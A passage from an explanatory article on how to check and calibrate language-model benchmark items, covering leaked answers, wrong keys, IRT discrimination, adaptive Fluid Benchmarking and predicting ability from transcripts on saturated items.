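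Some leaks are obvious when you read the item. In a question about four views of a bedroom, one option named a view and added that it was the only one satisfying all three conditions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, whose system generated the item, fixed the leak by giving all the options the same form.

BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of an item and checks it against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Its verdicts need checking. Human searchers had also found a copy in 86% of the cases where it reported one online, but it missed many others. It agreed with human reviewers about shortcuts in 82% of cases, while a program that never reported a shortcut would have agreed in 64%.

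If nobody finds a cue or a copy, the next step is to run the item on a still weaker model. An item that even this model passes may just be very easy. Repaired items also need a new check. Balepur and colleagues found that some of the options a model wrote as wrong answers to make MMLU-Pro harder were implausible, and others were correct.

Items B and C are both probably sound, although neither helps rank the strong models. The team should confirm that the weak models gave readable wrong answers on B. If C has four options, the correct answers from two weak models are no cause for concern, because when four models guess, at least two will be right 26% of the time.

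**Item D.** The first step is to compare the strong models' answers. If all four agree, someone should check whether their answer is right and the key is wrong. If they disagree, the item may just be very hard, and the weak models' two correct answers may be lucky guesses.

The prompt may also cause strong models to do worse than weak ones on an item. Hakim found 115 problems on which models of up to 10 billion parameters did better than models of 70 billion or more. In a follow-up with seven models, asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. On GSM8K and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the large models overtook the small ones. Some of the gain may be chance, because Hakim had selected problems that the large models tended to get wrong, and the gap didn't shrink on BoolQ,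 a reading test. Still, rerunning the strong models with a request for a brief answer takes little work, and if they then reach the answer key's answer by sound reasoning, the key can't be wrong.

**Item E.** If the strong models agree on one answer that is marked wrong, this again suggests an error in the key. If they don't agree, someone who knows the subject should solve the item without seeing the key. If that person reaches the keyed answer, the item can be kept for testing better models.

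Repeated runs help most with **Item F**. If all eight models pass about half the time, the wording may allow two answers, or the scoring may be unreliable. If two of the strong models always pass and the other two always fail, passing may require a separate skill or one of two reasonable readings of the item.

### A published example

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure in *Embodied-BenchForge*, in a system that writes benchmarks about robots, vehicles and drones. The system first makes a small trial batch and removes malformed items. It then compares results with and without the images, tests 11 models ranging from Qwen3.5-0.8B to GPT-5.5, and fits IRT curves. Because they have only 11 models, the researchers treat the curves as a diagnostic aid and don't use them to overrule the direct checks of an item.

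They also removed the checks one at a time while building a benchmark of drone images.

| Checks used | Items that met all requirements | Items with a slope of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 49.4% |
| All except IRT | 81.1% | 36.7% |
| All except the run without images | 73.5% | 37.2% |
| Inspection at the end only | 10.4% | 14.6% |

The run without images affected validity more than the IRT analysis did. The figures favor the full system somewhat, because the first result column measures requirements that the system enforces. The second column depends on rough slope estimates from 11 models.

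### Report two numbers for every item

One objection is that keeping only highly discriminating items will fill a benchmark with items like B, which can't rank the best models.

To avoid this, the team needs a second number for each item, such as the count of strong pairs that the item separates. Suppose the benchmark also has an item G, which two of the strong models pass and all other models fail.

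| Item | Strong/weak passes | High minus low | Strong pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4/2 | 0.5 | 0 of 6 |
| F | 2/2 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| G | 2/0 | 0.5 | 4 of 6 |

You can't distinguish G from C using only the whole-panel figure, or G from F using only the strong-pair count, but using both identifies G as the item most likely to help rank the leaders. The case for G is stronger if the two models that pass it are also the top two in the outside ranking.

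A team that wants to rank the strongest models should therefore use the whole panel to find faulty items, then choose among the rest by how well they separate strong models. With a large panel, the team can use item information at the strong models' ability level instead of the pair count. If too few items survive both steps, the benchmark needs harder items, because loosening the first step would only bring back faulty items like F.

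### What easy items are still good for

Easy items are useful for measuring weaker models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method that gives each model items suited to its level. The method uses two-parameter IRT curves fitted to results from 102 models on a public leaderboard. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. The next item is easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one.

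Fluid Benchmarking would therefore tend to give a sound easy item to a weak model and not waste a strong one's time on it.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints saved during the training of each of six models. The table compares the method with plain accuracy on randomly chosen items. Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that should measure the same ability. Variation is how much the score jumps from one checkpoint to the next, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

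| Items per benchmark | Rank distance, random | Rank distance, Fluid | Variation, random | Variation, Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Part of the improvement comes from scoring models by estimated ability instead of accuracy. To separate the two effects, Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability from randomly chosen items. With 100 items, this reduced the rank distance to 10.6, which is most of the gain, but it reduced the variation only to 17.8. The lower variation therefore comes mainly from matching the items to the model.

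On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the items that Fluid Benchmarking chose for one model were very easy at the start of training and became harder as the model improved. A benchmark without easy items would have measured little early in training.

Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most items with wrong answer keys, because they tend to have flat curves and so provide little information. In a session of 100 MMLU items, random selection included 0.75 mislabeled items on average, while Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. The mislabeled items remain in the benchmark, however, so ordinary scores still include them.

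### When every strong model passes

Results from weak models can show that a saturated item works, but not which strong model is best. To find that out, a team has to get more information from the strong models or give them harder items.

One source is the transcript, the record of how a model solved the task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of solved items can predict results on harder ones. For each half-year period, the researchers called an item saturated if the three best models from the previous period all solved it. They then tried to predict each new model's ability on the remaining items, as estimated with IRT, from its transcripts on the saturated items. They used only transcripts of correct solutions, so differences in score could not help the prediction.

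The best method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which showed more capability. Across 16 new models, its ability predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous period's models. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2. The baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. Three other methods, including one based on features such as length and writing style, had mean squared errors of 0.86 to 1.01 and weren't significantly more accurate than the baseline.

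| Domain | Error, baseline | Error, comparing transcripts | Significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |

The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, arrived in early 2025. Comparing them with older models underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning only reduced the error for reasoning models to 3.37.

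Commercial developers often hide their models' reasoning, which removes much of the useful information from their transcripts. On coding tasks, hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62. In a separate coding test, comparing transcripts without reasoning still beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcripts are therefore a promising way to compare strong models on saturated coding and cybersecurity tasks, as long as the new models work much like the old ones.

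Answer probabilities are another source. Two models may both choose the right option, one giving it a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.60. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* puts such probabilities into the same IRT analysis as ordinary right-or-wrong results, an approach called fractional-response IRT. For each model and item, the fit tries to make this quantity small:

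−[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

P is the chance of passing according to the item's curve. For an ordinary result, y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the result is a probability, y is that probability, so 0.8 counts as 80% of a pass and 20% of a failure.

In principle, this could distinguish a sound easy item from a giveaway without any weak models. For the item with a = 1.5 and b = −2, the curve gives probabilities of 0.995, 0.998 and 0.999 at θ = 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The corresponding log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are 5.25, 6.00 and 6.75, so they rise by 1.5 for each unit of ability, which is the item's slope. For a giveaway with a probability of 0.99 at every level, the log-odds stay at 4.6.

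A model's probability for the right option can differ from its chance of passing. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and always chooses its most likely option will pass every time. In the paper's data, 22 models had both kinds of results on MMLU, and their average probability for the right option was systematically lower than their accuracy. Scoring each model's most likely option as right or wrong removed much of the difference. The gap between 0.995 and 0.999 could also reflect how a developer's training affected a model's confidence.

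In simulations, adding right-or-wrong results from new models to data from 100 models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the fit gave the noisier results equal weight. The method also doesn't allow negative slopes. On MMLU's high school mathematics questions, it gave 121 of 270 items a slope of zero, and any items with a wrong key could be hidden among them. Probabilities can therefore help compare models that answer under the same conditions, but they are a poor substitute for weak models for finding faulty items.

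Harder items are still the most direct way to distinguish between the strongest models. Weak models will fail nearly all of them, so these items need the same expert check as item E.

New items also need new calibration. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items none of their 102 models solved all get essentially the same maximum difficulty. A better model would soon reach those items, and Fluid Benchmarking would have no basis for choosing among them. They propose refitting the curves regularly with results from newer models. The same results would show which items in a reserve have started to separate models and which ones no model solves yet.
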